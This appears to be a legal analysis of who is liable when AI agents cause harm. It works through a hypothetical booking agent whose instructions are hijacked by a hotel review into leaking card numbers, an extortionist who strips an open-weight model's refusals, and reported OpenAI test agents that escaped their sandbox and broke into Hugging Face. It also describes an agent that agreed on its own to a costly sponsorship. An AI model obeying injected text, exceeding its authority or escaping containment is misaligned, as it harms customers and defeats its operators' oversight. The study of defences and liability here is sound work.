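Krook proposes making it a crime to knowingly bypass an AI model's safeguards. Users keep finding ways around safeguards, however good they are, and Krook argues that the offence would give users, as well as developers, a duty to keep a model safe. Krook acknowledges that the offence could be too heavy a burden on people who jailbreak models for research or other harmless reasons.

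If prosecutors had to prove an intention to do harm, the new offence would add little in Britain. Someone who strips a model's refusals so that it can break into computers has adapted an article for computer misuse, which is already a crime under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, even if he never attacks anyone. The Fraud Act 2006 similarly punishes people who make or adapt articles for fraud, with a maximum sentence of ten years. The new offence would matter mainly for other crimes, such as making weapons. It would add more in the United States, where police might otherwise have to wait until an extortionist had done enough to be charged with an attempt.

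An offence that did not require that intention would be a mistake, because it would cover a teenager who tricks a chatbot into swearing and researchers who find weaknesses before criminals do. American copyright law already bans breaking digital locks, and officials have had to make exceptions for good-faith security research. Many developers also publish open-weight models under licences that allow anyone to modify them, so the offence would punish users for changes the developer had permitted.

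Even the narrower version would be hard to enforce where it is most needed. A company that hosts a model can detect some jailbreaks and report them. But the extortionist altered his model on his own machine, so the police would probably learn of it only after the attack on the clinic, when they could charge him with a far more serious crime.

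## Deciding whether the company running the agent must answer for it

Convicting the attacker would not repay the travel company's customers, and nobody has found the attacker. The obvious defendant is the travel company, which ran the booking agent and held the customers' card details. The customers can argue that the company must answer for its AI agent as it would for an employee, however careful the company was. They can also argue that the company was careless.

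### When a principal answers for an agent

Lawyers used the word "agent" long before software engineers did. In agency law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, called the principal, under the principal's control. Employees are the most familiar example.

Actual authority covers whatever the principal tells the agent to do and what the agent reasonably understands the principal to want. If a travel company tells a clerk to book hotel rooms, the bookings bind the company. Apparent authority depends on how the principal's conduct looks to outsiders. If the company gives the clerk the title of reservations manager but privately forbids discounts, a customer who accepts a discount can still hold the company to it, because the company's own conduct made the offer believable.

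An employer is vicariously liable only for wrongs within the scope of employment, meaning those that employees commit while doing their jobs. It is liable even if it told them to be careful. A delivery driver who speeds between deliveries is within that scope. One who drives off to visit a friend in another town is probably outside it, and judges have called such a trip a "frolic" since 1834.

An AI agent can overstep in much the same way. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. If a human assistant had done this, Heyneman would have had a good argument that he never gave the assistant actual authority to agree to the sponsorship. The organisers would have had to show apparent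 authority, meaning that something Heyneman himself did made it reasonable to think the assistant could spend that much. Heyneman ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

But a court can't just put the software in the assistant's place. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law by the American Law Institute, includes a comment that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent. Agency is a relationship between persons who both consent to it, and the agent owes the principal duties such as loyalty. A program cannot consent, owe a duty or pay damages for breaking one. The comment treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, so a malfunction has the same legal consequences as one in any other instrument, even if nobody anticipated it.

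The Restatement doesn't bind courts, and the comment is limited to programs as they existed when it was written, well before language models. Still, in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit similarly treated Perplexity's shopping assistant as the user's tool, though it was interpreting a statute on computer access. Contract law doesn't need to treat programs as agents, since most American states have a statute under which programs can form binding contracts that no human has reviewed.

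### Employee or tool

The best argument for extending vicarious liability is that a company shouldn't escape responsibility by changing who does the work. If a clerk carelessly sends a customer's card number to a stranger, the company pays. If the company replaces the clerk with an AI agent that makes the same mistake, it still runs the same business for the same profit, and the customer suffers the same loss. The company chose the agent, gave it instructions and could have switched it off. Vicarious liability would also spare the customer from proving carelessness using records the company holds. The law professor Mihailis Diamantis proposed in 2023 that the law should treat a corporation as employing an algorithm it controls and benefits from.

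Vicarious liability is hard to apply to an AI agent because it requires the employee to have done something wrong. A program has no duty of care to breach, so a court would have to invent a standard of care for it. The scope of employment is also hard to apply, because it often depends on whether the employee meant to serve the employer.

Yao would treat an agent that changes its own goals without checking with the user like an employee who wanders away from the job. Yao would use the interaction log to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. This approach fits the Davos episode, but it could work against victims, because an employer's defence gets stronger the further the employee strays. The companies with the most erratic agents would therefore have the strongest defence. Yao pairs the rule with strict liability for defective products, which would give some victims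 a claim against the product's maker.

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) doubts that the law needs much new doctrine. In Herbosch's view, AI agents largely resemble ordinary products, and tort law needs only specific changes, mainly for very complex systems and for systems that largely benefit people other than those running them. Herbosch points out that courts already deal with uncertain causes in medical malpractice cases, where it is often unclear whether better treatment would have saved the patient.

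Treating an agent as a tool still leaves its user liable for using it carelessly. Treating it as an employee therefore gives a different answer mainly when the company took reasonable care and the agent caused harm anyway. In that situation, calling the agent an employee amounts to strict liability. There may be good reasons for making companies that run agents strictly liable, but a legislature should decide that openly, and courts shouldn't impose it by pretending that software is an employee.

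### What a hijacked agent resembles

The comparison with employees is harder to apply to a hijacking, because the booking agent was following an outsider's instructions when it sent out the card details. Human employees sometimes do what outsiders want too, and the law treats them differently depending on why they did it.

Suppose a fraudster phones a clerk, pretends to be from head office and asks for customers' card numbers. A deceived clerk who hands them over is still trying to do the job, so the act falls within the scope of employment. The company is liable if the clerk was careless, but not if the trick would have fooled a reasonable clerk. A clerk who obeyed an order in a hotel review to send card numbers to an unknown address would clearly be careless. By this analogy, the travel company would be liable if its agent did the same.

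Choosing the standard is difficult. An agent that obeys instructions in a hotel review will always look careless compared with a human clerk, so that standard makes the company liable for every successful hijacking. The same agent may look ordinary beside other AI agents, since they all share the weakness to some degree. Evidence that rival products nearly always ignored the same review would be useful, but it would count against the travel company for choosing this product or the developer for making it.

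A bribed clerk is serving someone else, which usually takes the act outside the scope of employment. The UK Supreme Court reached that result in *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), where an internal auditor with a grudge had published the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues. The court held that the supermarket was not vicariously liable, because the auditor was pursuing a personal vendetta, even though his job had given him access to the data. The travel company would escape vicarious liability if its hijacked booking agent were like the auditor, but he had turned against his employer and the agent had not. The agent had no loyalty for the attacker to buy, and it processed the review in the same way as its other text.

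An employer can also lend a worker to another business, and the borrower may then have to answer for the worker's mistakes. On this analogy the attacker becomes the temporary employer, which does not help the customers. But the analogy fits badly because lending requires the lender's agreement, which the travel company never gave. Courts are also reluctant to release the original employer. In *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1947), a harbour authority had hired out a crane with its driver, under a contract that made him the hirer's employee. The House of Lords still held the authority liable for his careless driving, because the hirer could tell him what to lift but not how to work the crane. Similarly, the attacker in the hijacking case supplied one instruction, while the travel company had supplied the tools and permissions needed to carry it out.

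If the agent is a tool, the nearest comparison is a stolen car. An owner doesn't answer for a thief's driving as an employer would for an employee's, and many American courts have refused to hold owners liable even for leaving the keys in the ignition. Some make exceptions, as California's supreme court did in *Hergenrether v. East* (1964), when it upheld liability against people who had left a loaded truck overnight in a rough district with the keys inside. But the owner of a stolen car loses control of it, while the booking agent never left the travel company's systems. It was using the company's access when it sent out the card details, and the company could have stopped it at any point.

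The agent acted most like the deceived clerk, and David C's description of a model as a "confusable deputy" expresses much the same idea. But in law the agent is still a tool, so the customers would be unwise to rest their case on vicarious liability. They have a better case if they can show that the company gave the agent the card details despite knowing how easily such agents are confused.

### The company's own carelessness

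To win a negligence claim, the customers must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their loss. The claim doesn't depend on whether the agent counts as an employee.

Claimants may struggle to establish a duty of care, because courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence. American courts disagree about how far this rule protects companies that lose personal data. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), hackers stole the records of about 62,000 current and former employees of a medical centre. Pennsylvania's supreme court held that the centre had a duty to protect data it had collected and stored on an internet-connected computer, and that the employees could recover financial losses. The travel company's customers are in a similar position.

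The customers would then have to identify what the company should have done differently. Their most promising complaint is that the agent had too much access. An agent that compares hotels doesn't need card numbers, and one that makes bookings can use a payment token, a substitute number that a thief can't spend elsewhere. If the agent had held only tokens, the hidden instructions could not have made it hand over anything worth stealing. If the company could have used tokens cheaply, it will struggle to justify not doing so.

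The company might also have required a person's approval before the agent sent anything to a new address. A rough test from a 1947 American case is whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose an approval step costs $20,000 a year, the yearly chance of a theft like this one is 5%, and approval would stop half of such thefts. The step would then prevent an expected $25,000 of harm a year (half of 5% of $1,000,000), so a careful company would have added it. The assumption that approval stops half the thefts is the weakest of these figures, because people who approve dozens of harmless messages a day soon stop reading them. Even those who keep reading would have no sign of a theft if they saw only "contact hotel partner", so the company would have to show them the destination and the data.

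Monitoring usually limits a loss instead of preventing it, which affects how much the company owes. Suppose the agent sent out the card details at a steady rate over ten hours, and a sensible alarm would have stopped it after one hour. The missing alarm then caused $900,000 of the $1 million loss. The customers could recover the remaining $100,000 only by showing that the company should also have prevented the theft from starting.

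The travel company may reply that its competitors run their agents the same way. Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but courts can still find it inadequate. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios that would have picked up the forecast, even though few tug operators supplied radios at the time. The company's argument is weaker still when government agencies and the industry's association have published warnings about prompt injection. Its best defence would be a record showing that it read those warnings, restricted the agent and tested it against hidden instructions before launch.

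Customers in the EU have an easier route. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company that decides how to use people's data must compensate them for losses caused by a breach of the rules, including those on security. In a 2023 case about hackers who took data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a successful theft doesn't in itself prove that security was inadequate. But the organisation has to prove that its measures were appropriate, and it doesn't avoid liability merely because criminals did the damage. The travel company would therefore have to justify giving the agent access to card details, instead of the customers having to prove that it shouldn't have.

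### Companies and their chatbots

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's website chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. According to another page on the site, the airline did not give the discount after travel. Air Canada refused his claim. The tribunal wrote that the airline had in effect suggested the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

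The tribunal rejected this and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. It awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on what it told him. The decision therefore doesn't show that companies answer automatically for their AI, though people often cite it as proof that they do. It also doesn't bind other courts, and the case didn't involve an outsider interfering with the chatbot.

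The requirement of reasonable reliance also limits the ruling. In 2023 a visitor to a Californian car dealer's website instructed its chatbot to agree with whatever customers said, then got it to agree to sell him a Chevrolet Tahoe for a dollar. A person who tells a chatbot how to answer can hardly claim that it misled him. The hijacking case is different because the customers did nothing to influence the agent.

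Later rulings have mostly refused to let companies avoid responsibility by blaming their software, though on different legal grounds. In February 2024, a regional court in Kiel, Germany, held a business information service responsible for a false report that its software had produced about a company, because the service had chosen to publish automatically. In September 2025, a court in Hamburg issued an interim order against xAI over a false statement by its chatbot Grok, treating the statement as xAI's own. *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) is closer to agency law. A federal judge in California allowed a job applicant to pursue discrimination claims on the theory that Workday, whose software screened applicants, was the employers' agent. The agent under that theory was the software's supplier, which a court can order to pay.

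A company that took care can still avoid liability. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT gave a journalist a false statement that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist did not believe the statement and the host had not shown that OpenAI was negligent.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has written part of this into law. Section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, passed as AB 316 and in effect since January 2026, applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. They may not argue as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The wording covers developers, deployers, users, and third parties who remove a model's refusals.

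Section 1714.46 preserves every other defence. A defendant can still offer evidence that it didn't cause the harm, that it couldn't have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. The travel company couldn't argue that its agent acted on its own, but it wouldn't need to. It could still blame the attacker for writing the review and the developer for supplying a model that followed the review's instructions.

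The section doesn't create any liability either, so the customers would still have to prove negligence or some other wrong. Yao notes that the new law rules out autonomy as a complete excuse but doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between the user and the developer. The section matters most when no outsider intervened, as in the break-in at Hugging Face, because a company is then most tempted to blame the machine.

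The difference between raising a defence and denying part of the plaintiff's case is also unsettled. If a law requires the plaintiff to prove that the defendant acted knowingly, the defendant can answer that none of its staff knew what the agent was doing. That answer sounds much like "the AI did it", but it disputes something the plaintiff has to prove. A court that barred it would remove the knowledge requirement, which section 1714.46 doesn't clearly do.

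### The suits against OpenAI

That question could arise in the first of two suits over the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's testing agents. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CNBC described it as apparently the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems.

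LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which prohibits knowingly accessing a computer without permission or causing someone else to. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the complaint also alleges taking or using data and introducing a "computer contaminant". LASST cites section 1714.46 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents, but it still has to show knowledge. According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, LASST argues that the agents acted "knowingly" and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or in wilful blindness.

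A claim based on what the agents knew is doubtful if the law treats them as tools. Wilful blindness is a more promising argument, because OpenAI had seen its agents reach the internet and later resumed the tests. But suspecting that agents might get out of the sandbox falls short of knowing that they would enter another company's servers. The warnings would support a claim of carelessness far more easily than a claim of knowing access.

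LASST also has to show that it is entitled to sue. California's computer crime law lets the owner of an invaded computer sue, but Hugging Face is not a party to the case. LASST therefore sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private plaintiff challenge unlawful business practices if it has itself lost money or property. LASST alleges that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the incident. California's supreme court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association that had diverted staff time to oppose an insurer's policy. OpenAI could reply that briefing people about AI incidents is LASST's ordinary work. It could also argue that section 1714.46 concerns harm that AI caused "to the plaintiff", and that its agents harmed Hugging Face, not LASST.

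The group is seeking its legal fees, but not damages, and an injunction that forbids OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. Much of that order would repeat existing law. Lotz reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes the order would push the industry to change how it develops models. That seems likely only if the judge adds specific requirements or OpenAI fears being held in contempt. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident serious but the suit "completely without merit".

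California's own suit, filed in the same court on 16 November, is broader and avoids the problem of standing. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the incident "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and argues that it was "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws, without proper oversight, and broke its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI has also admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That admission matters because OpenAI can still argue under section 1714.46 that it couldn't have foreseen the harm.

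The state's first main claim is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading users and the public about how safely it tested its models. A court could decide that claim without deciding whose act the hacking was. The second is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole community. Californian courts have applied that doctrine to products before, most notably when they ordered paint makers to pay for removing lead paint from older homes. OpenAI can argue that lead paint stays on a wall until somebody removes it, while the break-in ended in July and there is nothing left to remove. The state answers that the testing continues and endangers anyone with a computer on the internet.

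The state wants an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, and the surrender of profits from the risky practices. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI would owe $200,000, a negligible sum for the company, if each of 80 losses of control were one violation, but up to $2.5 billion if the court counted a million misled users separately.

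OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports on the incident, stronger safeguards and continuing cooperation with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta disputes that OpenAI has cooperated. The state alleges that the company answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The objection about being singled out may soon matter less, because on 12 November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX companies as well as OpenAI (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for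 Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*).

Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Nobody had reported a ruling in his case or LASST's by then.

Neither court decision would apply directly to the hijacking case. LASST could describe OpenAI as both developer and deployer, but the travel company bought its model from an outside developer and can blame that developer.

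## Deciding whether the developer's model was defective

The travel company can argue that it bought a model that could not distinguish a hotel review from an instruction. Its customers may want to use the same argument against the developer, which probably has more money. They could sue the developer for negligence or bring a product liability claim, under which the maker of a defective product pays for the harm it causes, in principle even if the maker was careful. The product liability claim could fail because the model isn't a product, because it wasn't defective, or because the law doesn't compensate the customers' kind of loss.

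### Whether a model is a product

American product liability law developed around physical objects such as cars and water heaters, and it generally excludes services. Courts have also declined to apply it to ideas. In 1990, for example, a federal appeals court refused to apply it to the words and pictures in Dungeons & Dragons books. A hosted model fits this law poorly because customers use it over the internet, like a service, and because it produces text.

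The leading ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from a federal trial court in Florida. A 14-year-old boy killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot character, and his mother sued the company behind the app. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, the judge held that the app was a product insofar as the claims arose from its design rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The mother could therefore claim that the app failed to check users' ages. Berbari and Laws read the ruling as excluding product claims about what the characters said. The judge also let a claim proceed against Google as a possible component maker, because the mother alleged that the app relied on Google's model. A developer whose model runs inside a travel company's agent is in a similar position to Google.

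An early order in *Garcia* classified the app as a product for some claims, but the case settled before the court reached the merits. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says it is still unsettled whether generative AI is a product. That understates the order but fairly describes the law as a whole, because one trial judge's early ruling binds no other court.

OpenAI still denies that ChatGPT is a product. The National Law Review reported in May 2026 that the company calls it a "software based service". In October OpenAI asked another Florida court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University on that ground, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A California judge has grouped suits against the company under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (San Francisco County Superior Court,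 2026), but the title isn't a ruling that ChatGPT is a product. The judge in Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) only refused to pause a case while similar ones went ahead in state court.

Courts seem fairly comfortable separating claims about design from claims about content. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* describes how a court, ruling after a trial against Meta, rejected a free-speech defence because the claims concerned the platform's design features. The law firm Quinn Emanuel expects claims about an AI system's design to survive early challenges more often than claims about publishing other people's content.

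This distinction should make AI agents easier than chatbots to treat as products. The travel company's customers complain that software sent their card details to a thief, not that they read something upsetting. The developer could reply that its model only produced text, which the travel company's harness turned into an action. But a command to send a file is hardly the kind of idea that keeps books from being treated as products, and the developer trained the model to produce such commands.

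The EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product. DataGuidance, a regulatory information service, points to a recital under which the developer of software, including an AI system, should be treated as a manufacturer. The law is less clear in Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers "goods" and courts have never firmly decided whether that includes software supplied without a disc or a machine.

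### What makes a product defective

Most American claims about AI will concern the design or the warnings. The third recognised kind of defect, a manufacturing defect, occurs when one item differs from what its maker intended, such as a cracked bottle. Customers of a hosted model normally all get the same weights, so a single faulty copy is unlikely.

Many American courts find a design defective only if the claimant shows that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product wasn't reasonably safe without it. A car whose fuel tank ruptures in minor collisions is defective under this test if moving the tank would have cost $20 and made the car no worse to drive.

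The test fits language models imperfectly. The National Law Review observes that developers often can't trace a model's particular output to any identifiable piece of programming. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* adds that a system may change after release and that several companies may have contributed to it. But a claimant may not have to identify the faulty part. Suppose an expert gives two models the review from the hijacking case 100 times each, with the same tools and permissions. If the developer's model obeys it 40 times and a rival model obeys it twice, that is good evidence that someone knew how to build a safer model. The developer could still answer that the rival model costs ten times as much, or refuses so many ordinary requests that nobody would use it for bookings.

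Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test suits the customers much better, because hardly anybody expects a booking agent to follow instructions in a hotel review. But California's supreme court held in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) that the test applies only where people know from everyday experience how safely a product should perform. Jurors with no experience of a system that receives its instructions and strangers' text in one stream may have no useful expectations about its safety. The developer would also point out that its buyer was the travel company, which could have read about prompt injection.

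A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a danger. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects claims that suppliers did not tell deployers enough about the security and legal risks of letting agents act alone. The developer in the hijacking case would want to show that it clearly told the travel company not to combine card details with text from strangers. If it gave no warning, the customers would still have to show that a warning would have made a difference. That would be hard if the travel company's engineers already knew the danger and launched anyway.

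Negligence concerns the developer's conduct, whereas these tests concern the product. If a developer tested its model thoroughly but reasonably missed a safer training method that a rival was already using, it may not have been negligent. A court applying strict product liability could still find the design defective. In practice the two inquiries overlap heavily, because a court weighs much the same costs and risks when deciding whether an alternative design was reasonable as when deciding whether the developer was careful.

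If Ryan Calo is right that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable, negligence will be the main claim. Calo told Axios that negligence claims can still push companies towards stronger testing and controls, much as they have in computer security. The customers could try to show that the developer didn't test the model against hidden instructions, launched it despite bad results, or received a report of a working attack and did nothing for months.

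They would also need to show that the developer owed them a duty of care. In *Garcia* the judge found a duty, for the purposes of that early stage, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the company could control. A developer that only supplies the underlying model can foresee the risk equally well but has less control over it. It won't know that a customer has connected the model to a database of card numbers unless the customer tells it or the traffic makes it obvious.

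What counts as careful will also change. Frankfurt Kurnit thinks that running fairly autonomous agents with limited oversight may seem reasonable now but negligent later, once best practices are established. A court should judge the developer by what it could have known when it acted. But a developer that hosts a model chooses every day to keep supplying it, so it can't rely for long on the standards that applied at launch.

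States can avoid some of these difficulties by suing a developer for deception. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October. The attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about the safety of its products, and Iowa adds a separate count about testing autonomous agents. A state that proves deception doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT is a product or that a better design existed. For the same reason, a developer that described its model as safe for handling payments would be much easier to sue than one that published its failure rates.

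### How well developers can prevent prompt injection

Each of these tests depends on what a developer could have done. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks prompt injection may never go away entirely, and recommends reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks. He also cautions that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

The large developers broadly agree that prompt injection remains unsolved. In December 2025 OpenAI compared it to scams and social engineering, and wrote that it was unlikely ever to be fully solved. A month earlier, Anthropic had reported that about 1% of attacks on its browser agent succeeded in its own tests, and acknowledged that this was still a meaningful risk. Developers have an interest in describing the problem as unsolvable, since that makes each failure look less like their fault, but a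 government agency with no models to sell reached the same conclusion.

A single success rate can be misleading, as Anthropic's results for its Claude Opus 4.5 model showed in November 2025. On a benchmark of strong attacks from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of the time, so the model evidently resisted some attacks consistently and was weak against others. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 both failed on roughly 12.5% of single attempts. All three companies have since released newer models, so these figures are a poor guide to the risk today, but they show that attack success rates can differ by a factor of more than two between competing products.

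Tests can also make a defence seem stronger than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. A developer that tested its model only against a fixed list of old attacks might therefore look careful without having learned much about how well the model resists attack.

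Some defences are meant to make the model itself harder to fool. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers train models to rank instructions by source, putting the deployer's instructions above text from third parties. They also use classifiers, separate programs that flag suspicious inputs and outputs. These measures make a successful attack less likely but can't rule one out. The Forum therefore advises against relying on detection alone and recommends adding limits outside the model that no text can override.

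The simplest limits remove powers that the agent doesn't need. Some developers offer a "logged out" mode, in which the agent can browse but has no access to the user's credentials. Others let users grant access to sensitive information for a single task. The travel company could have had its agent read reviews and handle customer records in separate sessions, so that neither session had access to both.

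CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, lets an agent keep more of its powers. It turns the user's request into a small program before the agent reads anything from outside. A second program, called an interpreter, runs the steps and tracks where each piece of data came from. If a customer asks for a comparison of three hotels, the program might fetch the reviews, summarise them and display the result. Text in a review can't add a step that opens the card records, because the steps were fixed before the agent read the review. If a step sends data, the interpreter can check where the destination address came from and block the step if the address came from a stranger.

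This protection has drawbacks. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, the researchers reported that an undefended agent completed 84% of the tasks and CaMeL completed 77% with its security guarantees in place. The design handles requests like "do whatever this email asks" badly, because nobody can write the program until the agent has read the email. CaMeL also can't stop a dishonest review from making a bad hotel sound good. Somebody also has to write the security rules, which takes time, and they may make mistakes.

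Those figures allow a rough version of the alternative-design test. Suppose the travel company's agent receives 100,000 booking requests a year, earns $5 on each one it completes, and performs as the agents did on AgentDojo. The safer design would complete 77,000 requests instead of 84,000, costing the company $35,000 a year in lost profit. If that design removed a 5% yearly chance of a $1,000,000 theft, it would prevent an expected $50,000 of harm a year, so leaving it out would be unreasonable. At $10 a booking, the lost profit would be $70,000, and leaving it out would be reasonable by this test. The company would still have a weak case, because many customers whose requests failed would book by hand, and keeping card numbers out of the agent's reach might cost almost nothing.

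### Whether a flaw that nobody can remove is a defect

The developer argues that the law shouldn't demand the impossible. If every model can be fooled, no alternative design would have been certain to prevent the theft, and the customers are really objecting to language models in general. American law has long made allowance for useful products that nobody can make completely safe. The standard example is the early rabies vaccine, which sometimes caused terrible injuries but was the only protection against a fatal disease. A maker who prepared it properly and gave a suitable warning was not liable just because it was dangerous.

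The allowance for unavoidable dangers depends on whether the benefit of the particular capabilities that caused the harm was worth the risk, not on the benefits of language models in general. This weakens the comparison with the vaccine, which protected patients bitten by rabid dogs from a disease that is almost always fatal. Letting a booking agent open card records only saves the traveller from typing in a card number.

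Courts have sometimes held makers liable for dangers that they couldn't remove. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the English High Court considered patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no test to identify which. The court held that the infected blood was defective because the public was entitled to expect clean blood and nobody had told patients otherwise. It considered it irrelevant that the harm couldn't be avoided. Later English judges doubted this, notably in *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), and were willing to consider whether a maker could have avoided a risk and at what cost.

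EU law gives manufacturers a defence if scientific knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. The defence doesn't cover a danger the manufacturer knew about but couldn't fix, so it won't help the developer much, because prompt injection has been public knowledge since 2022.

A few American courts have gone further and accepted that some products shouldn't be on sale at all. In *O'Brien v. Muskin* (1983), a man dived into a shallow above-ground pool, and his hands slid apart on its vinyl floor. New Jersey's supreme court held that a jury could find the pool defective even if no better floor existed, as long as the pool's risks outweighed its usefulness. The state's legislature later narrowed that rule, and most courts are reluctant to abolish a whole type of product through a lawsuit. But a court could rule against the booking agent without going that far, because it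 would only have to find that an agent that reads strangers' text shouldn't also hold card numbers and be able to send them anywhere.

In the hijacking case, it seems better to judge the whole agent than the model alone, because the model's weakness did no harm until someone combined it with dangerous powers. A safer version of the agent was available, so the agent was probably defective even though no perfectly resistant model existed. That doesn't make the model itself defective. American courts generally hold a component's maker liable if the component was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into the finished product. A general-purpose model that resists attacks about as well as its rivals is probably not defective as a component. The developer's position would be different if its engineers had helped to design the booking agent, or if it had promoted the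 model for this exact combination of tasks.

A developer that sells a finished agent, with a browser, a mailbox and a payment card already connected, has chosen what the agent can do as well as the model it runs on, so it can't call the weakness an unavoidable feature of someone else's design. Anat Lior told Axios that frontier laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with a share for companies whose hosting or deployment choices contribute to the harm. That view is convincing for finished agents, but much less so for a bare model that a travel company has connected to its own records against the developer's advice.

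In the unleashing case, the clinic would have to find a different defect, since nobody hijacked the extortionist's agent. It could argue that the open-weight model was defective because its refusals were so easy to remove, but it would have trouble identifying a safer design. Researchers have worked on safeguards meant to survive retraining, but none has yet proved dependable against someone determined to remove them. Keeping the weights private would have prevented the alteration, but a court may regard a hosted model as a different product, much as it wouldn't treat a bus as a safer design for a motorcycle. The clinic would do better to argue that this model was too dangerous to publish, which again resembles a claim that the developer was negligent.

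### What the EU Directive covers

Under the Directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the American consumer-expectations test, but courts consider what the public may reasonably demand, not what a particular buyer believed. According to the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 Chart*, courts must also consider the effect of other connected products on the product, its ability to keep learning after sale, and safety requirements, including cybersecurity.

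Because the test for defects includes cybersecurity, vulnerability to an attack can itself be a defect. A product can be legally defective even when an attacker was involved, although how far a third party's act reduces the maker's liability is a separate question. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will add detailed requirements for connected products, including that, on the basis of a risk assessment, they reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. That rule will be hard to apply to prompt injection, a widely known vulnerability that nobody can completely close.

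Manufacturers also remain responsible for some failures after the sale. The Directive doesn't itself require developers to issue updates, but a developer can't defend itself by showing that its software was safe when sold if the defect came from a missing security update that was within its control. The developer of a hosted model clearly has that control. A developer that publishes weights can release an improved version but can't make anyone install it, and people who want to remove the old version's refusals are especially unlikely to do so.

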